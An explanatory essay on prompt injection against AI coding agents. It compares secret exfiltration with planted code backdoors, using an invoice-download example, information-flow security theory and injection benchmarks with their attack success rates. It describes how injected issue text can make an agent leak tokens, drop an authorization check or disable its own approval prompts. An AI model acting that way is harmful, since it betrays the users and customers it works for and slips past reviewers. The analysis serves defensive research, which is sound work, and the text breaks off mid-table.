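# Why backdoors injected into code are harder to catch than secrets leaked by coding agents

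## Two ways a hijacked coding agent can do harm

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. Earlier assistants suggested the next line while a programmer typed, but an agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug, and works through the steps with little or no help. As it works, it reads text written by many people, some of whom may want it to do something its user never asked for.

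An agent that follows such text can do two kinds of harm. It can send secret data, such as a password or an access token that lets a program into another system, to someone not entitled to it. Security engineers call this a confidentiality violation. The agent can also change the software it is working on to serve the attacker. This is an integrity violation, in which untrusted influence changes something people trusted. The second harm should be harder to catch because the agent is supposed to change code, whereas fixing a bug doesn't involve sending a token to a stranger.

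### What the agent reads and what it may do

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and described two common sets of tools. File tools read and write source code, and terminal tools run commands on the machine. Many agents can also fetch web pages or connect to outside services. Agents often ask the user for permission before taking a dangerous step, though some let the user turn these requests off.

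Much of this work happens on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Outsiders can file an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, on a public repository. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a fairly typical way. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent takes a task from an issue, a comment or a chat message, combines it with other context, and edits code and runs tests on a temporary machine. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to the project.

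GitHub limits this agent to one repository, where it can write only to one branch (a line of work kept apart from the main version). The agent receives only the secrets that the project has set aside for it, and a firewall blocks connections to unauthorised hosts by default. An agent on a developer's own laptop may have much wider access. Lee and colleagues examined eight agents, and with four of them could extract data from across the machine without the user's approval.

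An attacker's text can reach a coding agent through many of the sources it reads. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists several, including issues, pull requests, comments in source files, README files (a project's introductory page), package manifests, outside documentation and search results. It also lists rule files, which projects use to tell agents how to behave, and the descriptions that come with third-party tools.

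### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can post an issue without breaking into anything, and when someone's agent reads it, the agent acts on the planted text with whatever permissions its owner gave it.

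Crude commands are no longer typical of prompt injection. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu compare the most effective attacks to the social engineering that fraudsters use on customer-service staff. A filter on incoming text then has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. They conclude that designers should limit what a deceived agent can do, since some deception will succeed.

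The maintainers who run a project write its README, which visitors' agents read. But any outsider can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents read it, often with access to the project's credentials. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for real prompt injection attempts, counting only those in text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets, sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to make it give a false verdict, such as passing an issue it was supposed to screen.

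One of the sixteen side jobs asked for a backdoor. It requested a feature for a small game bot that would also have secretly awarded points to the person asking. On these figures, attackers on GitHub ask for secrets far more often than for altered code. But the census can miss requests for backdoors because it excludes attacks written in plain view, and a harmful feature request doesn't need to be hidden.

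### From issue to release

A leak can be over before the agent finishes its task. Changed code still has some way to go before it can hurt anyone.

The first checks are automatic. Tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. Copilot's agent also runs three security tools on its own work, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). CodeQL analyses the new code for potential vulnerabilities, a second tool checks newly added packages against a database of security advisories, and secret scanning looks for keys and tokens. If the tools report a problem, the agent tries to fix it before it finishes the pull request.

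Next, someone other than the author reviews the changes and approves them or asks for more work. Merging then adds the changes to the main version, and a release makes that version available to users. *Who Approved This?* (2026), by Adam Manji, analyses the development records of Bashi AI, a London startup where a change could enter the main version only with an approval from a second account and a passing test run. A push to the production branch went live automatically. The order differs at other companies, and Manji cites Anthropic as having moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment.

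It is uncertain how much human attention a change gets along this path. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those with one, 59% had comments from AI reviewers only, 10% had comments from humans only, and the rest had both. So about 16% of all the pull requests had a human reviewer on record, though somebody may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

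People do not seem to neglect agents' code in particular. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects and found that a human reviewer took part in about 30% of those by agents and 31% of those by people. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people.

Even a recorded approval doesn't show that a person reviewed the code. In the first two weeks of strict enforcement at Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding those from an automatic dependency updater, had the required approval. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead, who kept no record of which approvals reflected a personal decision. Since September 2026, an AI reviewer can also approve changes openly. GitHub's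 *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the option, which is off until an administrator turns it on. A high volume of merges can also make it harder for people to review each one. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, and Manji cites the company's figure of over 30,000 a day.

### What the attacker gets

Security analysts often describe an attack as a path from a source to a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the system, here the stranger's text. The sink is the point where data leaves or takes effect. Teaching slides from UT Austin list a coding agent's dangerous sinks as the shell (its command line), files, the network, GitHub and cloud services. A leak, or exfiltration, usually ends at a network request or another outgoing message, while an attack on code ends at a write to a file.

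Papers do not label these harms uniformly. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which an injected instruction adds secret settings to a debugging report, which an agent then emails to a teammate. They classify this under "data flow integrity", although the victim loses confidentiality.

It helps to separate three things an attacker may obtain, because studies of "hijacked" agents often mix them.

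The attacker may be able to run a command on the machine. Lee and colleagues ran commands of their choice through five of the eight agents they tested. A command can do either kind of harm, since it can send a key off the machine or alter a file. A monitor can log or block the command as it runs.

A configuration change lasts longer. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in which text in an issue could lead Copilot to change its own settings so that it later acted without asking the user. Microsoft patched the flaw by requiring the user to explicitly turn on the setting that lets Copilot skip approval. The fix was simple because the flaw depended on one known setting in one known file.

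A harmful change to source code has no such fixed location. The agent is supposed to edit source files, the harmful edit may be in any of them, and the harm comes from its effect on the running program. Success rates for "code injection" need careful interpretation because Maloyan and Namiot's category of that name includes both planted backdoors and flaws that let an attacker run commands.

The harmful code can take several forms. A vulnerability is a flaw, accidental or deliberate, that an attacker can exploit. A backdoor is code that deliberately gives hidden access or privileges to someone who knows about it. The two may look identical, since the difference is why the code is there. A malicious dependency is a third-party package, extension or add-on that brings harmful code into the software that uses it. The agent's own edit may then be just a line naming the package. Malicious add-ons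 often steal credentials, so an integrity violation can also lead to a leak.

### One bug report, two outcomes

Suppose a company runs a web application where customers download their invoices. A stranger files an issue about a real bug that makes downloads fail when a customer's name contains an accented letter. The issue also contains an injected instruction, which a coding agent reads when a developer asks it to fix the bug.

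In the first outcome, the agent fixes the bug but also sends an access token to an outside server. The token appears in an outgoing request during the agent's session, perhaps for a fraction of a second, before any pull request exists. A firewall or network monitor can detect it, and so can anyone who later reads a session log that includes the request. Because the company already knows what its token looks like, a program can search for it without understanding the bug, provided the token is sent in a form the program can match. The reviewer of the pull request is unlikely to catch this, because the proposed code contains only a correct fix.

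In the second outcome, the agent puts a backdoor in the code instead of leaking a secret. It rewrites the download function so that accented names work, but the new function no longer checks that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so anyone with an account can download anyone's invoice. The tests pass because they cover accented names but don't check whether one customer can download another's invoice. From the moment the agent writes the flaw until the company replaces that version, everyone with access to the repository can see the code that contains it. But they can recognise the flaw only if they know that invoices are private to each customer and notice that the new function doesn't enforce this. Once the software is live, an unauthorised download may look like any other in the server's records.

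The agent or a programmer could write exactly the same function by mistake. Even a reviewer who finds the vulnerability cannot tell from the code whether it was deliberate.

### What "caught" can mean

Whether the missing check is harder to catch than the leaked token depends on who is meant to catch them. There are four possibilities, and a result about one is only weak evidence about the others.

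The agent may notice the injected instruction and refuse it or warn the user, in which case neither harm occurs. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Those attacks typically try to get secrets out of a conversation, so their failure is evidence about leaks, not backdoors. An agent that refuses to send a token to a stranger may still accept a bad suggestion about how to write a function.

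An automatic check may catch either kind of harm. For leaks, OpenAI describes a mechanism that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then either asks the user or blocks the transmission. For code, the checks are tests and scanners such as CodeQL. The two kinds of check need very different information in advance.

A reviewer may notice the problem before merging. Review mostly concerns code, and the reviewer may be a person, an AI model or a person reading a model's summary. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed reported usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). Both said that review had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data. Two colleagues answering their own manager are thin evidence, but the invoice example also shows why a reviewer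 may need to look outside the diff, since the rule that the new function breaks may not appear in the changed lines.

After release, a customer, a security researcher, or a developer who returns to the same file may also notice the backdoor, or an investigator may find it once the attacker has used it. Developers may be less likely to return to code that an agent wrote. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a survival analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people modify agents' code less often than human code, although a larger share of the changes to agents' code are corrections.

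In one respect, the missing permission check is easier to defend against than the leaked token. It harms nobody until the release, so a reviewer who spots it the day before prevents all of the damage. Once the token has leaked, the company can only cancel it and find out what the thief did in the meantime.

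## What a checker must know to recognise a leak or a backdoor

Backdoors are harder to catch than leaks because of what someone has to specify before a system can check for either. The formal theory of computer security gives no obvious reason for the difference, since its classic models of secrecy and integrity are mirror images, and a system that can enforce one can enforce the other.

### Two models that mirror each other

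Both models came out of US military work in the 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) defined a security compromise as unauthorised access to information, either without the right clearance or without a need to know. It gives every file and every running program a level, such as Secret or Unclassified. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reduces the later versions to two rules that let information move up levels but never down. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and it may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

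The rule about writing exists because programs can do more than their users know. Sandhu's example is a text editor that works as expected but also copies the user's confidential files to a place where its supplier can read them. The user is honest, so the rule has to restrict the program. A hijacked coding agent is much like that editor.

These rules protect secrets but not accuracy, because an Unclassified program may write to a Secret file and could corrupt it. Kenneth Biba's model, set out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), addresses this damage. One example is a database of transport routes that many ordinary programs need to read but that must be accurate in a national emergency. A single level cannot express that anyone may read the data but few may change it, as a public project's source code also requires. Biba therefore gave everything a separate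 integrity level and reversed the two rules. A program may read only from its own integrity level or higher and write only to its own level or lower, so untrustworthy information cannot move up.

Biba called this policy the "dual" of the secrecy policy. Sandhu shows that if low integrity is put at the top of the ordering, Biba's rules become Bell and LaPadula's, and writes that "there is no fundamental difference between the Biba and BLP models". The mathematics of the labels therefore doesn't explain why backdoors are harder to catch.

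### How labels follow data

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general theory behind both sets of rules. It starts from a set of security classes and a relation A → B, which holds when information in class A may flow into class B. Anything computed from information in both A and B belongs to their join, written A ⊕ B, which must be the lowest class into which both may flow. If there are finitely many classes, and one of them (public information, say) may flow into any class, the classes form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

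When a program computes a value from several inputs and stores it in a file, the step is secure only if the join of the inputs' security classes may flow into the file's class. Denning shows that a sequence of steps is secure if each step is. A checker can therefore examine operations one at a time, without needing to know what the program is for.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. In Denning's example, a program sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even when the program never changed b. Denning calls this an implicit flow.

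All this labelling is meant to secure noninterference, a property Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. SRI, the research institute where they worked, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can affect what is later visible to the other. Secrecy therefore requires that changing the secret does not change the public output, and integrity requires that changing the untrusted input does not change anything trusted.

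Researchers now apply these ideas to AI agents. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, built a command line that tracks labels while an agent works, and they use two policies:

- Data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.
- An action may go ahead only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls these "permitted flow" and "trusted action". Its secrecy label is a list of readers, and the join keeps only the names on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. Integrity has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted.

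### Both checks on the invoice bug

In the invoice example, a stranger reports that downloads fail for customers with accented names, and injected text in the report makes the agent act against the company.

To catch the leak, the check needs a list of secrets with their permitted readers and a list of sinks to watch. The access token's permitted readers are the company and the service that the token opens. When the agent prepares a request to the stranger's server, the check doesn't find that server among the permitted readers and blocks the request. It needs no information about invoices or accents. The company can write both lists before any issue arrives and use them for every later task.

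The check can be too strict, because everything the agent writes after reading the token carries the token's label, even a harmless fix that it is about to post on a public repository. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this problem and a partial remedy, which is to put the sensitive data in a variable that the agent can pass along without reading. This works well for a token, which an agent can use without seeing it. A plain search of outgoing traffic for the token's characters also avoids the excess labelling.

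The stranger's bug report is untrusted text, so the integrity policy forbids the agent to change trusted source files after reading it. This blocks the backdoor, but it also blocks the correct fix, which depends on the same report and therefore carries the same label. Strict noninterference would require the agent to write the same code whatever the stranger reported, which would make bug reports useless.

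| What the agent does | May all outgoing data go where it is going? | Did only trusted sources influence the agent? | Can customers download only their own invoices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixes the bug and sends the token to the stranger | No | No | Yes |
| Fixes the bug but drops the ownership check | Yes | No | No |

Only the last column separates the backdoor from the correct fix, and neither policy contains it.

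Hiding the untrusted text in a variable helps less here, because the agent has to understand the issue to act on it. A separate model could read the issue and pass on only a choice from a fixed list, such as the name of the function that fails. That would keep out untrusted advice on how to rewrite the function, but it would also lose details that many fixes need.

Biba ran into the same difficulty in 1977. One policy in his MITRE report lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Biba admits that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs and must restart to recover. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) found that turning on flow checks cut the share of tasks their AI agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because the integrity rules rejected plans that acted on outside data. Their benchmark was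 not about programming, but a coding agent that works from public issues probably depends on outside text at least as much.

### The rule that nobody wrote down

Biba's MITRE report defines a system as having integrity if it performs as its creator intended, and assumes that somebody outside the system has already established that it did so at the start. The labels only protect this original state from tampering. The report compares such a system to a person of integrity, who keeps to a code of conduct whether or not it is a good one. A component may itself be malicious or, more likely according to the report, incorrect. The report leaves those cases to program verification, which checks a program against a statement of what it should do.

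Every bug fix is new code, so nobody has yet established that it behaves properly. Everyone at the invoice company may assume that invoices are private to each customer, but the function the agent has just rewritten may be the only place where anyone wrote this down.

*SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) describes the same gap for people who build code scanners. The source code alone may not show which functions handle secrets or perform sensitive operations, so somebody who knows the project has to mark them. The paper adds that developers often write code without considering security properties, because other concerns come first.

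Qu and colleagues argue that agents in general lack an adequate definition of correct behaviour. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for a realistic C compiler. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, which prescribes far less. Under part of their proposed definition, irrelevant material in what an agent reads must not change its decision. But they call material irrelevant if it leaves a correct reasoner's answer unchanged. To apply this to "fix the download bug", someone would already have to know what a correct download function does.

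The gap is much smaller when someone has written the rule down. SAGA searches Python code for types of vulnerability that an expert has defined in advance, and in a test on 108 known vulnerabilities it found all of them with one false alarm. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, go further and prevent code that breaks certain rules from running. They express each rule as a type, a category that the programming language checks before the program runs. In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from a particular database. The function that adds an entry accepts only records of a "trusted" type, and only a lookup in the database can produce such a record. The language therefore rejects any program that tries to add an invented entry.

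The invoice company could similarly make a function that checks who is logged in the only way to obtain an invoice. Code written to skip the check would then fail before it ran, regardless of who wrote it or why, as long as the agent could not also edit that function. This kind of backdoor would be about as easy to catch as a leaked token. But the company would have to think of the rule first, and most of an application's rules are specific to that application, whereas the rule that a token must not go to strangers has the same form everywhere.

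### What no program can decide

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This is another reason to expect backdoors to be hard to detect, but its importance is easy to overstate.

The invoice rule shows why. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever give a customer somebody else's invoice, it could also tell whether any program that has nothing to do with invoices ever finishes running. We could add a final step to that program that hands out the wrong invoice, then give the combined program to the checker. The combined program breaks the rule exactly when the original program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in general whether a program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

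Fred Cohen reached a similar result for viruses in the 1980s. He supposed that some procedure could identify every virus, then imagined a program that applies the procedure to itself. The program does nothing if the procedure classifies it as a virus and spreads otherwise, so the procedure is wrong in both cases.

Both results concern a single procedure that has to be right about every possible program. A checker may still judge most of the programs people actually write correctly, especially if it may reject anything it cannot verify. A short download function is usually not hard to analyse. Both proofs also start from a property that has already been defined, and the invoice company has not yet defined one. Rice and Cohen explain why no backdoor scanner can be perfect, but not why an ordinary scanner would miss this particular backdoor.

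Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) is closer to the practical problem. Schneider considered a monitor that can only watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment in a single run, such as "Send nothing after reading this file." One run can't show whether an output depends on a secret, because that takes a comparison with runs in which the secret was different. A monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, which will stop some harmless messages.

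The rule "give customers only their own invoices" also meets Schneider's condition, so a monitor on the live web application could enforce it. A monitor on the coding agent could not, because the agent only saves a file, which it has permission to do. The forbidden step comes later, when one customer downloads another's invoice.

Even a careful reading of the source code may not reveal a backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, described a compiler that added a backdoor to a login program while compiling it and copied this behaviour into new versions of itself, although the source code of both programs was clean. Thompson concluded that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than to check the code. A hijacked agent undermines that trust too, because it lets a stranger shape code submitted under a trusted developer's name. However,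 Thompson's attack requires control of the compiler, and David A. Wheeler later showed that a second, independent compiler can expose it. The invoice backdoor doesn't need a compromised compiler, and it is visible in the source code.

### Endorsement and intent

A policy that blocks every fix prompted by a public issue needs exceptions to be usable. Security researchers call such an exception endorsement, which means deciding to treat material from an untrusted source as trusted. Approving a pull request is one example.

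In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for agents around this step. An untrusted value can reach a sensitive tool only after a person or a checking model confirms it at a gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. They proved that untrusted values cannot bypass the gate, using computer-checked proofs for the core of the system. Every attack they consider therefore depends on a single decision that somebody can audit. The proofs do not guarantee that this decision is a good one, because, as they write, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

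*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) takes a similar approach in a small programming language for agents. A program has to mark each endorsement, so a reviewer can find every place where the program relaxes the integrity rules. The paper also proves that these endorsements leave the secrecy guarantee intact.

How hard an endorsement is depends on what the person has to decide. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares a confidential design document with published papers, one of which contains an injected instruction to install a package. Flowsh prompts the user for approval, with a warning that confidential data may leak and protected files would change. The user can refuse without reading the package's code, because the document shouldn't go to an unknown server and nobody asked for the package. In the invoice example, the developer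 asked for a change to the download function. A warning that untrusted text influenced the change would be accurate, but the developer would already know that, having pointed the agent at a stranger's bug report.

Frequent warnings can make users less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as they see more of them. Most of those requests may well deserve approval. But a system that also asked users to endorse every fix based on a public issue would add many more such requests.

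A reviewer may also want to know whether a flaw was deliberate. The reviewer cannot tell from the code alone, since a careless programmer could have written the same function. The evidence has to come from the code's history: the issue, the agent's session log or other changes from the same source.

Integrity labels can help with that history. Biba described a variant that records, for each file, the least trustworthy information that could have influenced it, without blocking anything. Once somebody had found the missing ownership check, an investigator could use this record to trace it back to the stranger's issue. The record would be much less useful for finding the flaw if most of the project's files carried the same mark. A checker can recognise a leak before establishing intent, because a stranger obtaining a token is a violation whether the agent was hijacked or just made a mistake.

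### Leaks can be undecidable too

The leaked token is an easy kind of leak to recognise. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else, which he called the confinement problem. A program can signal through features of the system that nobody designed for communication, which Lampson called covert channels. In one of Sandhu's examples, a program with access to secrets either fills a large amount of memory or leaves it free, and another program detects which by requesting memory itself. Without work to limit them, covert channels could carry several million bits per second. Denning and Sandhu both leave covert channels out of their models. Denning also cites a proof that, in general, it can be undecidable whether an access right will leak to a given program.

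Even ordinary data flow is hard to track completely. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL, a leading flow-control defence for agents. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that a program takes, so it can miss the implicit flows that Denning described. It also runs inside a retry loop that it doesn't track. Whether the system blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. A list of secrets also can't cover everything a company wants to keep private, because an agent could paraphrase a confidential plan in words that no list contains.

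So no check will catch every leak. Denning responded to undecidability by looking for restrictions that make security easy to decide, even if they forbid some harmless things. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, published the following year, applied this approach to the confinement problem. Its method can prove, before a program runs, that supposedly public results do not depend on confidential inputs, and it is simple enough to include in most compilers. For passwords and tokens, a checker can use an even simpler restriction and look only for known secrets at known sinks. This catches plain cases, such as a token being sent to an unknown server, but misses cleverer ones.

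A company can also remove what a leak depends on. An agent without access to the token cannot send it to anyone, and an agent without a network connection has far fewer ways to send anything. But the company can't take away the agent's ability to change code, since that is the agent's job. It can put certain files off limits, scan for types of flaw that somebody has defined, and use fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs to provoke unusual behaviour. However, the new download function finds an invoice and delivers it, which is normal behaviour by every general standard. A tool can flag this as a fault only if somebody has specified who is allowed to have that invoice.

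## How benchmarks decide that a leak or a malicious change has happened

Researchers who test coding agents plant the attacks themselves, so they know which rule a backdoor will break, while a company may not. Their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing AI systems, give an agent ordinary work along with a planted attack. A scoring check, often a short program, then tests whether the payload (the harmful action the attacker wants) took effect. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it did. For each kind of harm, the researchers had to find evidence that a check could detect, which was much easier for some kinds than for others.

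### Four checks in one benchmark

Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* is a small public benchmark with 45 bug-fixing tasks. Ten contain no injected instruction and test whether an agent refuses harmless work. The other 35 contain an injected instruction in an issue, a code comment, a README or a configuration file. Fifteen of these instructions are meant to make the agent leak data, ten to make it run a command, and ten to make it change its working environment in a lasting way, which the benchmark calls persistence.

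The benchmark detects leaks using canaries, which are unique made-up secrets planted in files and in the machine's settings. It counts a leak if a canary appears in the agent's messages or tool output. Nothing leaves the test machine, which has no network connection. The check could therefore count an agent that merely printed the machine's settings while looking for the bug.

To score commands, the benchmark puts a different marker in each injected command and searches the record of the agent's tool calls for it.

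Detecting persistence takes more work. Before the agent starts, the scorer computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do) of every file in the workspace. Afterwards it looks for new or altered infrastructure files, such as the project's list of required packages or the scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a version. The same test would be useless on ordinary source files, because fixing the bug changes them too and a hash can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

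The fourth check uses an AI model to decide whether the agent explicitly flagged the injection. Only this check requires judgement, and it assesses what the agent wrote to the user, not the code.

None of CodeIPI's 35 payloads contains an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw into source code. Suppose an agent followed an injected instruction to remove the ownership check from the invoice function. No canary or marker would appear, and the hashes of the infrastructure files would not change. If the tests passed, CodeIPI would record that the agent had resisted the attack and completed the task.

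The benchmark's scores, published on 9 April 2026, are now mostly of historical interest. They cover models from 2024 to early 2026, which resisted between 69% and 97% of the injections. Five days later, Inspect Evals corrected the leak check, which had not been searching the results of tool calls for canaries, so the published scores may miss some leaks. Agents that resisted an attack rarely noticed it; across four models and 140 injected tasks, an agent flagged the injection only once.

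### Leaks chosen because a program can count them

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, studied how a developer's choices affect an agent working in a project that contains malicious code. Their benchmark, CIPR, has 1,920 instances combining 20 real projects with four kinds of task, four styles of request, three sets of agent rules and two versions of the attack. The attacker's goal is always exfiltration, which they call "the most prevalent and measurable threat" to coding agents. An attack succeeds if a mock attacker server receives a request whose body contains the planted secret. This test is stricter than CodeIPI's because the agent's machine has to send the secret, not just display it.

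A separate AI judge decides whether the agent warned the user. Security rules made agents warn users more often but did not clearly reduce leaks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run. The task made more difference than the rules. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover other harms, such as persistent compromise, so the 8.6% figure doesn't measure how often an agent fixing a bug would accept a backdoor.

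Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also considered measurability when choosing the ten attacks in *CARI*, where injected instructions reach the agent through the responses of a service that another developer controls. One of their three criteria was that success could be verified through "an unambiguous tool-level outcome". The theft of a key succeeds only if the exact canary reaches a mock endpoint. For a malicious dependency, the agent has to install a particular package or add it to the project's configuration. Another attack requires the agent to add the attacker's exact key to a list of keys that may log in. Merely describing the action or printing the command doesn't count.

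By these checks, 94.8% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. The two key thefts succeeded in 98% and 94% of attempts, the package installation in all 300, and the added login key in 80%. So neither the harmful changes nor the leaks were consistently easier to cause. The scoring check could identify the package because the researchers had chosen it, so the package attack's perfect score doesn't show that a reviewer would have missed it.

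Other benchmarks score planted code in similar ways. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a planted script prints two unique markers. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes backdoors in its benchmark, TrojanBench, and also verifies them with fixed checks.

### Scoring the damage

A benchmark can also look for the damage instead of examining the code. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) gives agents access to real test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. An AI judge reads the record of each run to decide whether the attack succeeded. When a successful attack would leave evidence, the researchers also inspect things like sent mail, transaction records and firewall settings.

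Only four of LivePI's 169 cases involve a software package or repository containing malicious code. In these, the attacker wants to email out wallet files, forward a summary of the inbox, switch off the firewall or transfer money. LivePI therefore counts the attack as successful when the intended action happens, whether or not anyone could have recognised the code as malicious beforehand. All four attacks succeeded against four of the five models, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, but four cases are too few to estimate a general rate. This kind of check would also miss a package that did nothing until months later.

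*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) compared fixed checks with an AI judge on the same runs. The fixed checks look for traces such as a request to the attacker's server, a change to a protected file or a characteristic command. The two methods disagreed on 10.8% of runs. In about three quarters of the disagreements, the judge flagged a compromise and the fixed check found nothing. In the 50 disagreements the researchers inspected, the agent had usually started on the attacker's task without producing the expected trace. When only the fixed check flagged an attack, the cause was usually a coincidence, such as a web request that the agent would have made anyway.

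The scoring method can change which model looks safer. GPT-5.4 had a lower attack success rate than Gemma-3-12B when the judge scored the attacks (12.6% against 18.7%), but a higher one when the fixed checks did (19.6% against 11.8%).

In a sample of 219 runs that deliberately included many difficult cases, the judge also missed 24 of the 60 in which human annotators thought the agent had complied with the attacker. A panel of three AI models agreed with the annotators much more closely. However, the annotators could read the injected instruction beside the agent's record, so they knew what to look for, whereas someone reviewing a pull request usually doesn't.

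### Flaws that need their own exploit

Researchers can score vulnerabilities in source code automatically if they know which vulnerability to expect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to run pre-written exploits against the finished program and see whether any works.

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, used a similar method to study a planted attack. They gave agents 36 programming tasks, with and without malicious guidance that discouraged safety checks in the code. Each task came from a real flaw with a known input that crashed the program. New code counted as secure if it compiled and this input no longer triggered an error detector. This test is about as mechanical as a search for a canary, but it covers only one flaw per task, and the researchers acknowledge that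 other vulnerabilities stay undetected.

Benchmarks for malicious code changes also face a problem that leak benchmarks mostly avoid, because agents write insecure code even without an attacker. An agent has little reason to send a canary to the attacker's server unless the attack worked, so one arrival is strong evidence of a leak. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 204 pairs of solutions, one written with the malicious guidance and one without. In 30 pairs, exactly one solution was secure. The insecure one had been written with the guidance in 15 of these pairs and without it in the other 15, a split that chance alone might have produced.

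A benchmark can measure leaks by counting the secrets that reach the attacker, but to measure planted flaws it has to compare how often flaws appear with and without the attack, which takes many more runs. This benchmark ran each task only once per condition, so its results can neither confirm nor rule out a small effect.

### The answer key

The invoice backdoor would be easy to score without reading the code. A researcher who had planted it could write a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice. If the test receives the invoice, the payload took effect.

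The invoice company could run the same test only if someone there had thought of it. A benchmark can therefore detect with perfect accuracy whether a backdoor was inserted, even when a company has no practical way to find it.

The check for leaks is more useful outside the laboratory than the check for malicious changes, because a company can search for its own tokens and plant its own canaries. The company still has a harder job than the researcher, who knows where the secret will go and in what form.

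*VulContextBench* (2026) puts an agent in a position closer to a defender's. The agent receives a commit (a recorded set of changes) and must decide whether it introduces a vulnerability. The agents tested often opened the relevant code while exploring the project but left it out of the evidence in their final reports.

Even this benchmark needs an answer key, which takes far more work than planting a canary. For each candidate, the benchmark's creators have to establish four things:

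- The vulnerability is in a public catalogue and has a known fix.
- This commit introduced it, and did not merely touch the same line later.
- The commit changed how the code worked, and did not just reformat or import it.
- An attacker could reach the flaw at that point.

A benchmark's answer key can contain only vulnerabilities that someone has found, so the benchmark can't measure how well an agent would do on those that everyone has missed.

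### Which attacks get measured

Leaks may be overrepresented in the literature if researchers prefer attacks they can score. CIPR and CARI both give ease of measurement as a reason for their choices. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same kind of attack that checked for stolen credentials but did not check the code the agent wrote.

The balance varies between benchmarks, however:

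| Benchmark | Attacks | Leaks among them | Closest it comes to altered source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIPI | 35 injected tasks | 15 | A changed infrastructure file |
| CIPR | 1,920 instances | All | None |
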